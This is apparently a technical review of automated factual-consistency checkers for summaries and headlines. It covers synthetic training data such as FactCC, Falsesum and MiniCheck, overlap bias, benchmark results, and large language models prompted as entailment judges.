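The new names and numbers come from the article, so these swaps barely change the overlap with it. The program also repeats or deletes a few words at random to imitate the flaws of generated text.

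FactCC is a BERT model trained on about a million of these examples, half of them false. On 503 summary sentences that the researchers labelled by hand, its balanced accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 51.5% for BERT trained on MNLI. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MNLI because the researchers removed its neutral pairs, so the model trained on it never saw a claim that the premise neither supports nor contradicts. Such claims are a common kind of error in summaries. On the 373 pairs of correct and incorrect sentences from Falke and colleagues, FactCC put 30.0% in the wrong order, compared with 32.4% for the best earlier model.

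A version of FactCC that also highlights suspect words caught a typical error, in which a summary recombined words from its source into a false statement. A publicist, Angela Moore, had said that the musician B.B. King was home from hospital, but the summary read "Angela Moore was back home resting and enjoying time with his grandchildren". With the highlights, crowdworkers checked summaries 21% faster, and their chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.16 to 0.25, which is still low. Most of the errors FactCC missed violated common sense, and such errors are hard to generate with rules.

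False sentences made by rules can also be recognizable without the article, as "Charlton coach Bordeaux" is. *Falsesum* measured this by training RoBERTa to classify FactCC's sentences as true or false without the articles. RoBERTa was right 82.15% of the time, compared with 50.84% for always giving the more common answer. A checker trained on such data can therefore learn to spot odd sentences instead of comparing them with the article, which is of little use against real summarization errors because they are usually fluent. This may be why a model trained on FactCC's examples did little better than guessing on the summaries that copied most, even though overlap is roughly balanced in those examples.

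### Withholding the right words

*Falsesum* replaces the rules with a text generator that learns to write plausible false summaries. Its example of an intrinsic error starts from the human-written summary "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges", and the method has four steps:

1. A parser extracts predicates (what happened) and arguments (who, to whom, where) from the article and the summary. The predicates include "plead guilty to", "appear before" and "face", and the arguments include "Two Pennsylvania judges", "many children" and "the corruption scandal".
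2. A program replaces some of the summary's predicates and arguments with blanks. Here only "federal fraud charges" remains, with two blanks before it.
3. The generator, a small version of T5, trains to restore the original summary from the blanked one and the shuffled lists, which still contain the right words.
4. To produce a false summary, the program removes the right words from the lists. The generator fills the blanks with the most plausible words it has left and writes "Many of the children face federal fraud charges."

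For extrinsic errors, the right words are missing during training as well, so the generator learns to make something up. It turned "The Alliance is pressing for action at the climate change conference" into "The Alliance is planning to impose limits on emissions".

The researchers trained the generator on one part of the CNN and *Daily Mail* data and ran it on another. They added 100,000 of the resulting examples to MNLI and trained RoBERTa on the combined data. For comparison, they also trained it on MNLI plus the same number of examples from FactCC, the adversarial dataset ANLI, or DocNLI. DocNLI has long premises, and some of its false examples are news summaries in which a language model replaced words and sentences.

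| Training data | FactCC test set | Reranking | QAGS | SummEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 57.93 | 51.40 | 52.73 | 48.75 | 51.43 |
| MNLI, article split into sentences | 72.07 | 68.03 | 71.08 | 55.32 | 66.63 |
| MNLI and ANLI | 53.91 | 55.76 | 53.54 | 49.56 | 53.19 |
| MNLI and DocNLI | 58.13 | 53.58 | 57.10 | 52.59 | 55.35 |
| MNLI and FactCC | 73.87 | 67.29 | 73.50 | 60.04 | 69.02 |
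| MNLI and Falsesum | 83.52 | 72.90 | 75.05 | 65.18 | 74.17 |

The reranking column gives the percentage of Falke and colleagues' 107 articles for which the model ranked a correct summary first. The other three give balanced accuracy on collections of news summaries. (The published averages for MNLI alone and for FactCC don't quite match their rows, which average 52.7 and 68.7.)

DocNLI's long premises hardly helped, so MNLI must lack something besides long premises. Falsesum's examples helped most, but they had an advantage in the tests because most of the test summaries are also of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. In reranking, the Falsesum model put an incorrect summary first for 27.1% of articles. Falke and colleagues had already reached 28.0%, one article more, by comparing single sentences with BERT trained only on MNLI.

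Removing the intrinsic errors from the Falsesum data lowered the average by 5.03 points, and removing the extrinsic ones lowered it by 2.22. For headlines, removing the extrinsic errors might have the larger effect, because they were far more common in the one-sentence BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied.

Pairing a true and a false summary of each article mattered less. When the researchers kept only one of the two for each article, the average fell by 1.06 points. The true and false summaries still came from the same two sources, so they overlapped with their articles about as much as before, and the result doesn't show that matching overlap is unimportant. Testing that would require false summaries that share fewer words with their articles than the true ones do.

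The generator sometimes wrote a true summary by accident. The researchers checked 200 of its supposedly false summaries and found that 14% of those from the intrinsic setting and 19% from the extrinsic setting were not false. One article reported that cocktail sales had risen by more than 10% in two years, and the generator wrote "Cocktails have soared in popularity over the past two years". Labeling such a summary "false" teaches a checker to reject faithful rewording. Label errors probably matter more when the two summaries are alike. Ye and colleagues, who trained summarizers on pairs of summaries, concluded that similar pairs work better than dissimilar ones if the labels are accurate enough.

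Falsesum's false summaries also contain cues that they are false, though fewer than FactCC's. Without seeing the article, RoBERTa correctly classified 69.38% of Falsesum's summaries as true or false, compared with 78.46% for DocNLI's. Guessing would get 50%. Some of Falsesum's output is plainly odd, such as the claim that the footballer Luis Suarez "took three minutes to ignite symbolism".

### Why adversarial examples helped in one test and not another

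ANLI added less than two points to the average in *Falsesum*, but it had looked more useful two years earlier. *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models* (Barrantes and Herudek, 2020) trained three models on MNLI and then on ANLI, and tested them on the 373 sentence pairs.

| Model | Correct order, MNLI | Correct order, MNLI and ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 71.31% | 75.33% |
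| RoBERTa | 78.55% | 82.57% |
| XLNet | 79.35% | 80.96% |

The main difference is that the premise is a single sentence in this test and a whole article in *Falsesum*. On reranking, the *Falsesum* test most like this one, ANLI raised the score by 4.4 points, about as much as it did for BERT and RoBERTa here. But the score started at 51.4%, close to chance, because the model could barely use a whole article as a premise. ANLI seems to improve a model's judgment of short texts without teaching it to find the relevant part of a long one. The tasks also differ, since ordering two sentences requires no threshold.

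RoBERTa's 82.57% is close to the 83.9% that Falke and colleagues measured for people. That is encouraging, because word overlap is little help in telling apart pairs like the two Malcolm Fraser sentences. RoBERTa also did better than FactCC, which put 30.0% of the pairs in the wrong order. Even BERT trained on MNLI alone got slightly fewer wrong, 28.7%, in Barrantes and Herudek's test. Barrantes and Herudek couldn't explain why their BERT did so much better than the one Falke and colleagues had tested.

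Some of the remaining errors are ones we would expect from overlap bias. In one source sentence, a man called Saleh said that a masked militant who appears in several beheading videos was a senior figure in an extremist organisation. RoBERTa strongly preferred the summary in which Saleh himself "appears in several beheading videos". Other errors may be faults in the test. In one pair, the "correct" and "incorrect" sentences differ only by the word "the".

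### AlignScore

AlignScore, released in 2023, was trained on varied data instead of matched pairs. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes its training and scoring. Its developers converted datasets for seven tasks, including NLI, question answering, paraphrase detection and fact-checking, into 4.7 million context-claim pairs and trained RoBERTa on them. To score a summary, AlignScore divides the article into chunks of about 350 tokens and compares each summary sentence with every chunk. It then uses Falke and colleagues' formula to combine the scores.

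In two of the tests that Wang and colleagues ran, the true and false examples have nearly equal word overlap. SummEdits contains true summaries and false versions that a language model made by editing them. AlignScore's AUC on SummEdits was 80.6 and SummaC's was 59.6, a much larger gap than on ordinary collections of summaries. PAWS contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words, but only some of the pairs are paraphrases. AlignScore reached 98.3 and SummaC 88.2, but AlignScore had trained on other pairs from PAWS. Overlap is not exactly equal in either test, because an edit can introduce a new word.

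AlignScore was still unreliable on small changes. In one example, the article said Napoleon married the Archduchess Marie Louise, who was 18. A claim that called her "Mari Louze" scored 0.97. In another, the article gave the height of some mountains as "2,000 ft", and the score of a correct claim fell from 0.98 to 0.02 when the claim left out the comma.

Wang and colleagues tried to fix this by adding examples with altered names and numbers to a cleaned tenth of AlignScore's data. They also replaced RoBERTa with DeBERTa, a later model of the same kind that had already been trained on NLI data. Average AUC over four benchmarks rose from 79.6 to 83.1. In a separate breakdown, the altered names and numbers accounted for only 0.4 points of the gain, so most of it came from the cleaner data and the different starting model.

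### Changing the article instead of the summary

*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a checker whose training examples keep the claim the same and change the document. One of its two methods starts from a claim that a person wrote:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined.
3. GPT-4 writes a document containing all these sentences, which gives a true example.
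4. GPT-4 writes another document with one sentence missing. If GPT-4 judges that the remaining information no longer supports the fact, the same claim with this document is a false example.

For the claim "The library's 40,000 books will go to the central branch", the two supporting sentences could be "The library has 40,000 books" and "All the library's books will go to the central branch". If either sentence is missing, the claim is not fully supported.

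In the second method, GPT-4 summarises part of a real document. A program then removes one sentence at a time while GPT-4 judges which facts still have support. Each method produced about 7,000 examples. The researchers added 21,000 from ANLI and trained Flan-T5, a version of T5 with 770 million parameters.

Because the same claim can occur with both labels, a model can't learn much from an odd claim like "Charlton coach Bordeaux". But the method does not fully match word overlap between the two labels. Removing a sentence also removes its words, so a claim will often share fewer words with the document that fails to support it. In the library example, "central" and "branch" disappear with the second sentence, unless they occur elsewhere. A model could still get some of these examples right by counting shared words.

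The researchers tested the checker on LLM-AggreFact, which combined ten datasets of human verdicts on news summaries, meeting summaries, answers to search queries and other text. These are the average balanced accuracies:

| Checker | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold tuned for each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC (convolutional) | 62.1% | 71.3% |
| SummaC (zero-shot) | 67.9% | 70.4% |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | 72.2% |
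| MiniCheck | 74.7% | 75.1% |

MiniCheck leads AlignScore by 4.3 points with the default threshold and by 2.9 with tuned thresholds. The first figure is more relevant to a publisher with no labelled headlines. MiniCheck's accuracy hardly depends on tuning.

Most of this comes from the synthetic examples. Without them, the same model scored 59.9%, and with either set alone it scored at least 71.5%. The researchers also tried a simpler method, closer to *Falsesum*, in which GPT-4 summarised news articles and then inserted errors. A model trained on that data did worse than guessing on new claims that required combining sentences. Since the researchers had made those claims with their first method, the test was bound to favour that method. The labels in MiniCheck's training data are also noisy. Three of the researchers checked 80 examples, and the automatic labels were right for 80% of those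 from the first method and 78% of those from the second.

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *FactCG* that MiniCheck's training claims were simpler than real ones. About 57% of the claims that language models made when summarising news combined two or more linked facts, compared with 29% of the claims from MiniCheck's second method. They had GPT-4o turn a document into a graph of people, places and things and the relations between them. GPT-4o then wrote a claim covering three or four connected relations and deleted one of those relations from the document to make the false example. If this removes only the link between names and leaves the names in the text, overlap should change less than when a whole sentence is deleted. The deletion determines the label, so no model has to judge whether the document supports the claim, but the label would be wrong if the deletion were incomplete.

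### Checkers since 2025

More recent checkers also write out their reasoning or an explanation. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) presents ClearCheck, which can reason before it answers, but its accuracy is about the same when it answers directly. Si, Wang and colleagues reused the FactCG data in *FaithLens* (2025). They had a DeepSeek model judge and explain each example, and dropped examples where the model's verdict disagreed with the existing label. Further filters removed unhelpful explanations and repetitive examples, leaving 28,000 of the 52,000 examples. They trained their checker with rewards for correct verdicts and for explanations that led a weaker model to the correct verdict.

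Si and colleagues compared five checkers on twelve datasets by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful items. The last two columns show the results on news summaries.

| Checker | Parameters | Training examples | Average | CNN and *Daily Mail* | BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4.7 million | 75.6 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| FactCG | 435 million | 52,000 | 78.2 | 76.9 | 68.1 |
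| ClearCheck | 8 billion | 82,000 | 80.1 | 72.8 | 78.6 |
| MiniCheck (larger version) | 7 billion | 35,000 | 80.7 | 70.0 | 72.7 |
| FaithLens | 8 billion | 28,000 | 86.4 | 84.9 | 79.0 |

Without the filters, FaithLens averaged 81.2, so cleaner data explains much of its lead. Small differences in the table mean little, because papers can report very different scores for the same checker. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports 87.2 for ClearCheck on the CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries, 14 points higher than the figure from Si and colleagues.

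These averages mix summaries at every level of overlap, so they can't show whether the newer checkers have less overlap bias. *Falsesum* remains the clearest case of a checker tested at separate levels of overlap. The evidence for MiniCheck is indirect. Ramprasad and Wallace found that it lost less accuracy than SummaC on summaries whose surface features suggest the wrong verdict. FactCG, ClearCheck and FaithLens report their main results by dataset, and a high score on a dataset where most false summaries contain words absent from the source would be weak evidence that a checker can judge headlines that recombine the source's words.

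Synthetic training data can also improve a checker mainly on similar data. *FISCAL* (2025) trained MiniCheck further on synthetic claims about finance. The checker's F1 score rose from 67.3 to 86.4 on test claims made in the same way, but only from 53.1 to 60.7 on Fin-Fact, a separate financial benchmark. The results of *InFi-Check* (2026) may have the same limitation, because it used one method to generate both its 15,660 training examples and its benchmark, although people verified the benchmark.

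Some newer detectors don't train on the text of the claim. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) describes one that uses statistics of a language model's attention, the mechanism that relates each word to the others. Using a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it had an AUC of 87.3 on RAGTruth, a set of language models' answers and summaries, compared with 88.1 for the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. Attention often links repeated words, so this kind of detector could be measuring copying. A test on true and false summaries with equal word overlap would therefore be especially useful.

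*Focus On Facts* (2026) shows how the choice of true training examples can cause new errors. It trained a model to measure whether two texts state the same facts. A false summary of an article about Liverpool football club combined real names from the article with invented claims about Raheem Sterling and drugs. After training, the model gave it a similarity score of 0.89, up from 0.41. The true examples in training had kept every fact in the source, so the model also learned to penalise omissions. Its score for a summary of a story about Chelsea and the footballer Yoshinori Muto, which experts had rated fully consistent, fell from 0.91 to 0.45. A headline leaves out nearly everything in its article, so a check with this fault would reject most faithful headlines.

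## Large language models as entailment judges

A general-purpose language model can check a headline without first being trained on labelled pairs. The user gives it a prompt containing the article, the headline and an instruction, such as "Does the article support every claim in the headline? Answer yes or no." Researchers call a model used this way a judge, and it performs the same task as an entailment classifier.

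### From instruction to verdict

A publisher can't adjust a threshold if the model only outputs "yes" or "no". But a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so if the provider discloses these probabilities, a program can use the probability of "yes" as a score.

Other prompts ask for a rating from 1 to 5. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a procedure from G-Eval, an earlier method. The procedure rescales the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5" to add up to 1, then uses them to calculate an average rating. If the rescaled probabilities are 0.02, 0.08, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.30, the average is 3.88, which rounds to 4.

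The choice of rating scale can affect how well a model's scores agree with human ratings. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) had models rate the coherence of news summaries on several five-point scales. With Qwen2.5-14B, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.47 on a scale from 1 to 5 but 0.31 on a scale from 2 to 6. These models are small and now old, and the study measured coherence rather than faithfulness, so the result is mainly a reason to test a scale before relying on it.

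For longer summaries, a program can split the text into claims and have a model judge each one. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) gives a two-step prompt for this. One model lists every checkable claim in a text, worded so that each makes sense alone. Another model then gets a separate prompt for each claim and judges whether that claim is correct. To check a headline, the second model would instead have to judge whether the article supports the claim.

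A model can also write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which seems to help most when the grammar is difficult. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, as in its title. Reasoning raised the accuracy of Anthropic's model Claude from 18.0% to 58.8% on the hardest questions about the most deeply nested plausible sentences, but lowered it from 95.0% to 82.5% on some questions about the simplest sentences. Few headlines are nested like this, though, and the trained checker ClearCheck was about as accurate without reasoning as with it.

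### Judging without MNLI training

BERT was nearly balanced on HANS before fine-tuning and strongly biased after it. A prompted model does not undergo that fine-tuning, which removes the most direct known cause of overlap bias.

It could still acquire the bias in other ways. Its training data may have included NLI datasets, and few developers disclose what they used. In ordinary text, statements that reuse a source's words also tend to be true. Even in *SEA-NLI*, whose builders filtered the data to reduce such cues, the ratio of shared words to all distinct words in the two texts was highest for entailed pairs, at 0.41, compared with 0.34 for contradiction and 0.30 for neutral pairs.

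The published HANS scores for prompted models are much better than BERT's, but they come from older models:

| Model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI | 84% | 52% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 80% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 91% | 82% |

The GPT-4 figures are from *C2PO* (2025) and the others from *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, which also quotes 75% on HANS for a pre-GPT-4 version of ChatGPT. The studies used different prompts, which probably explains part of the differences between these figures.

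A higher HANS score doesn't always mean a better judge. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* added a graph of each sentence's meaning to GPT-4o's prompt, which raised its accuracy to 87% on HANS but lowered it to 75% on MNLI. The graphs made small differences in wording more noticeable, so the model answered "not entailed" more often, sometimes when the meaning was the same. *C2PO* describes a debiased model that reached 99.6% on HANS but only 65.9% on MNLI.

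Nobody seems to have published HANS scores for the leading models of 2026, and their errors can't be predicted from GPT-4o's. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It uses NLI pairs built so that they could not have been in any model's training data. The premises were sentences added to Wikipedia after 1 September 2026. Two language models that were not among those tested generated the hypotheses, and volunteers checked the labels. Some hypotheses imitated MNLI's style, while others avoided its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions.

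The researchers then deleted all the nouns, which leaves a person too little information to judge many pairs, and measured how much of each model's above-chance accuracy remained. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, kept 47% of it on the cue-free pairs, falling from 97.3% accuracy to about 63%, where chance is 33%.

| Model | Cue-free pairs, accuracy on full text | Kept without nouns, cue-free | Kept without nouns, MNLI style |
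|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 98.0% | 57% | 75% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.0% | 45% | 54% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.3% | 47% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.6% | 49% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 94.6% | 51% | 60% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 94.6% | 54% | 73% |
| Grok 4.7 | 93.9% | 42% | 50% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 93.2% | 37% | 52% |

With the nouns missing, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs, so all of them can use that dataset's cues. They apparently had not memorised the test, since the researchers found few of MNLI's longer hypotheses in the training data that were public. With the full text and no cues, the models were right at least 93% of the time. The pairs were easy, because the researchers included only those where the volunteers' labels matched the intended one, but the results show no sign that any model depends on shortcuts when it has the text.

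But these are hypothesis-only cues, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis do not determine whether lexical overlap influences the models. The HANS pairs are public and would take little compute to run on current models, although a model may have seen them in training. New headlines that recombine an article's words would make a better test because a model is less likely to have seen them.

*Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) compared two smaller prompted models from 2026 with two people on 315 Hebrew pairs, using labels derived automatically from other datasets.

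| Judge | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-mini | 95.2% | 80.0% | 45.7% |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 87.4% | 95.2% | 56.0% |
| Annotator 1 | 87.5% | 96.2% | 63.2% |
| Annotator 2 | 91.4% | 94.3% | 81.2% |

In a headline check, labeling a contradiction as neutral does no harm, but labeling it as entailment would mean wrongly accepting the headline. The human scores also suggest that some of the contradiction labels were doubtful.

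### Standings on LLM-AggreFact

More is known about accuracy on faithfulness data. LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark on which MiniCheck's developers tested it, now has eleven datasets and a public leaderboard. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, recorded the standings on 15 November 2026 and added their own system. These are the balanced accuracies of the top systems, with separate columns for the two sets of news summaries:

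| System | Average of eleven | CNN and *Daily Mail* | BBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5% | 76.5% | 74.9% |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5% | 67.6% | 78.6% |
| Clef | 79.0% | 67.3% | 75.7% |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7% | 65.5% | 77.9% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7% | 67.2% | 75.5% |
| d1-ultra | 78.5% | 63.9% | 77.6% |

The last five are decision models, which several companies released in 2026 and which answer closed questions with probabilities instead of writing text. GauntletScore combines two decision models with a general-purpose frontier model. Hobbs and Hinson don't name any of the three. The system counts evidence against a claim only if two of the three models agree. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, but they stopped changing the system before the test and released its verdict on every claim.

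The ranking of the systems means little. GauntletScore's 95% confidence interval runs from 78.5% to 80.5%, so it could be performing the same as most of the others. The labels are also public, so any of these models may have been trained on them.

Hobbs and Hinson also tested the frontier model without the other two, using a single instruction, on a sample of 2,992 claims. It scored 79.6%, and the full system scored 80.0% on the same claims, a difference well within the margin of error. A strong general model with one prompt is therefore about as accurate as the best specialised systems. MiniCheck scored about 75% in 2024, on ten of the datasets, so progress on this benchmark has been modest. The benchmark itself may be part of the reason, since all of the leading systems score close to 60% on ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions.

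Averages hide large differences in the kind of error. On the sample, the frontier model accepted 79.7% of the supported claims and caught 79.5% of the unsupported ones. The two decision models inside GauntletScore, used alone, accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught only about 67% of unsupported ones. On news summaries in the full test, the contrast is sharper:

| System | CNN and *Daily Mail*, supported accepted | CNN and *Daily Mail*, unsupported caught | BBC, supported accepted | BBC, unsupported caught |
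|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 97.4% | 36.8% | 76.5% | 75.1% |
| Decision model B | 98.2% | 33.3% | 84.9% | 62.3% |
| GauntletScore | 95.0% | 57.9% | 64.9% | 85.0% |

The systems accept nearly all summaries from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, including many with false claims, and these summaries copy heavily from the articles. They reject many more of the faithful summaries from the BBC, which are heavily reworded. Overlap bias and reverse overlap bias would produce this pattern.

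There are other explanations, however. The CNN and *Daily Mail* items are whole summaries of several sentences, mostly right with one wrong detail, and a model that judges the whole summary at once can easily miss that detail. GauntletScore was right on 15 of these items where decision model A was wrong, in eight of them because it checked one sentence at a time. The set also had only 57 unsupported items. The frontier model did well on this set on its own, scoring 75.0% on the sampled items. Anyone could test for overlap bias directly by sorting the claims in GauntletScore's published verdicts by lexical overlap within each dataset.

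The BBC column is the better guide for headlines because its summaries are single sentences. GauntletScore rejects 35% of the supported ones, which is too many for a publisher that deletes whatever fails. Its confident acceptances are much more useful. The two decision models both accepted 5,911 claims from the full test with high confidence, and were right on 98.7% of them. A publisher could let such headlines through and send the rest to an editor or a more expensive model.

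Summarizers have improved, but their output still needs checking. Hobbs and Hinson quote a leaderboard from the company Vectara, dated 22 October 2026, where the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates between 6.5% and 19.2% when summarizing a given text. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had an error rate of 5.6%. But Vectara measures these rates with its own automatic detector. If newer models reword more and the detector has reverse overlap bias, some of their apparent errors could be faithful paraphrases.

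### What the judge already knows

In Ramprasad and Wallace's tests, GPT-4o-mini was less affected by padding and harmless edits than most trained checkers, but it sometimes judged a summary using information from its training instead of the source.

To measure this, they used Wikipedia articles and altered copies in which a false claim had replaced a true one. For example, an article might say that a bridge opened in 1932, and its altered copy 1931. The original then supports a summary that says 1932 but not one that says 1931, and the reverse is true of the altered copy. The model should judge by the article it is given, whatever it knows about the bridge. GPT-4o-mini ranked the unsupported summary above the supported one for 0.2% of the original articles and 3.1% of the altered ones. The average gap between the two scores was also smaller for the altered articles.

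News often covers events that happened after a model was trained. Suppose a city's new mayor resigns within months of being elected, and a generated headline names the previous mayor instead. A judge trained before the election may rate the wrong name as more plausible than the right one. A judge can also accept a detail missing from the article because it matches something learned in training. For example, a judge trained on text that dates London's mayoral election could accept the "2016" that the journalist added when summarising the Goldsmith article.

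The 3.1% can't be used as an error rate for headlines. Most news adds to the facts a model has learned without contradicting them, so conflicts should be rarer than in the altered articles. But the test counted only complete reversals in ranking, and a smaller shift can be enough to push a false headline's score over a threshold. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024. Newer models might follow the source more closely, but they have also learned more facts that could conflict with it. Repeating the test with them would show which effect is larger.

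Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave six newer models yes-or-no questions from biomedicine without the evidence passages. The models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, so they could answer many of the questions from knowledge alone. We therefore can't use a benchmark about familiar facts to determine whether a judge used the source, although this result doesn't show that models ignore a passage when they have one. *Caliper* (2026) replaced the familiar nouns in two sets of questions about causes and effects, and the average accuracy of nine frontier models fell by 30 points on one set and 18 on the other. Those questions are not entailment tests, and changing the nouns may have removed information that the answers depend on.

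The prompt given to a judge can at least specify the intended criterion. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) compares two criteria on 900 answers to quiz-style questions. Under the faithfulness prompt, the judge marks an answer wrong if it contains anything the reference answer doesn't support, while under the correctness prompt, it does so only if the answer contradicts the reference or states something false. The human labels followed the correctness criterion. For most combinations of judge and answering model, switching to the correctness prompt brought the verdicts closer to those labels, mainly because the judges stopped flagging true statements that weren't in the reference.

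Asking whether a headline is "accurate" or "correct" can lead the judge to use outside knowledge, so the prompt should instead ask whether the article supports the headline. The judges responded to this change of criterion, but to different degrees. The results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed that a judge's capability alone does not determine how strongly the faithfulness prompt affects it.

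### Shared words inside the model

Language models can also compare texts without a prompt. Each layer of a model turns a text into lists of numbers, called representations, which a program can compare to measure how close two texts are. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested whether this closeness reflects meaning or shared words. They took a sentence, a paraphrase in different words, and a distractor that reused most of the sentence's words but meant something else. A representation passed if the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor.

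The Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models failed throughout their layers, although later layers did better. Models trained specifically to measure similarity were nearly perfect when the distractor named a different person or place, but struggled when it changed only an attribute or a relation, such as who did what to whom.

This affects measures that score summaries by similarity. The researchers had a language model write texts that reused the words of BBC articles without summarising them. BERTScore, which compares representations of words, scored these texts at least as high as the real summaries in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which measures the probability a model assigns to a text, did so in 20%.

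Neither figure is an error rate for a prompted judge. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are, not whether one follows from the other, whereas a judge processes both texts together and answers a question about them. The study does show that a publisher shouldn't use a similarity score to replace a judge or to decide which headlines to send to it.

### Unstable and incomplete scores

A prompted judge's verdict can depend on how the instruction is worded, a problem classifiers don't have. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same tasks, each worded in five ways that people had rated as largely equivalent. The task closest to checking a headline was groundedness, which meant rating from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supports an answer.

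Repeated runs across the models agreed at 0.89, corrected for chance, when the prompt was fixed and the output had almost no randomness. When the wording of the groundedness prompt changed, average agreement fell to 0.69. People given the reworded instructions, on a mix of tasks, reached 0.80. The models' agreement on groundedness ranged from 0.55 for GPT-4o to 0.90 for Kimi-K2.5, so the instability isn't inevitable. The measure also counts a 4 and a 5 as a disagreement, although both would pass most thresholds.

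Randomness can make a model's answers about as inconsistent as changes in wording can. Across all task types, agreement between wordings averaged 0.40. With the prompt fixed but the temperature, which controls randomness, raised to 0.7, agreement between runs dropped to 0.39. A publisher should therefore set the temperature to zero where the provider allows it. Combining the verdicts from several wordings also helps. The researchers' selective version gave 86% of the benefit of using all five wordings, at about twice the cost of a single prompt instead of five times.

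They argue that newer models have the same problem, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o agreed at only 0.25 on summarization. But that figure measures agreement between the two models, and it could be just as low if each model's own judgments were perfectly stable.

A judge's score may also leave out information that the model has. Haldar and colleagues prompted Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 to rate 1,600 news summaries, and recorded each model's internal state just before it gave the rating. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the experts' ratings from a few dozen features of that state. For consistency, which here means that the summary doesn't contradict its source, agreement with the experts was as follows, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance:

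| Model | Judge's own rating | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.532 | 0.694 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.639 | 0.557 |

On faithfulness, the probe clearly beat Qwen's rating but did worse than Gemma's. On the other criteria, such as coherence and fluency, it beat both models' ratings. For faithfulness, only one of the two models therefore provides evidence that a judge's internal states contain more information than its ratings. The comparison also favours the probe, which had trained on 1,280 of the experts' ratings, while the judges had only an instruction. Other summaries of the same articles could appear in both its training and test data, so it may have partly learned which articles tend to get poor summaries. Even if the gain is real, a publisher could use the probe only with a model whose internal states are accessible, which excludes most commercial services.
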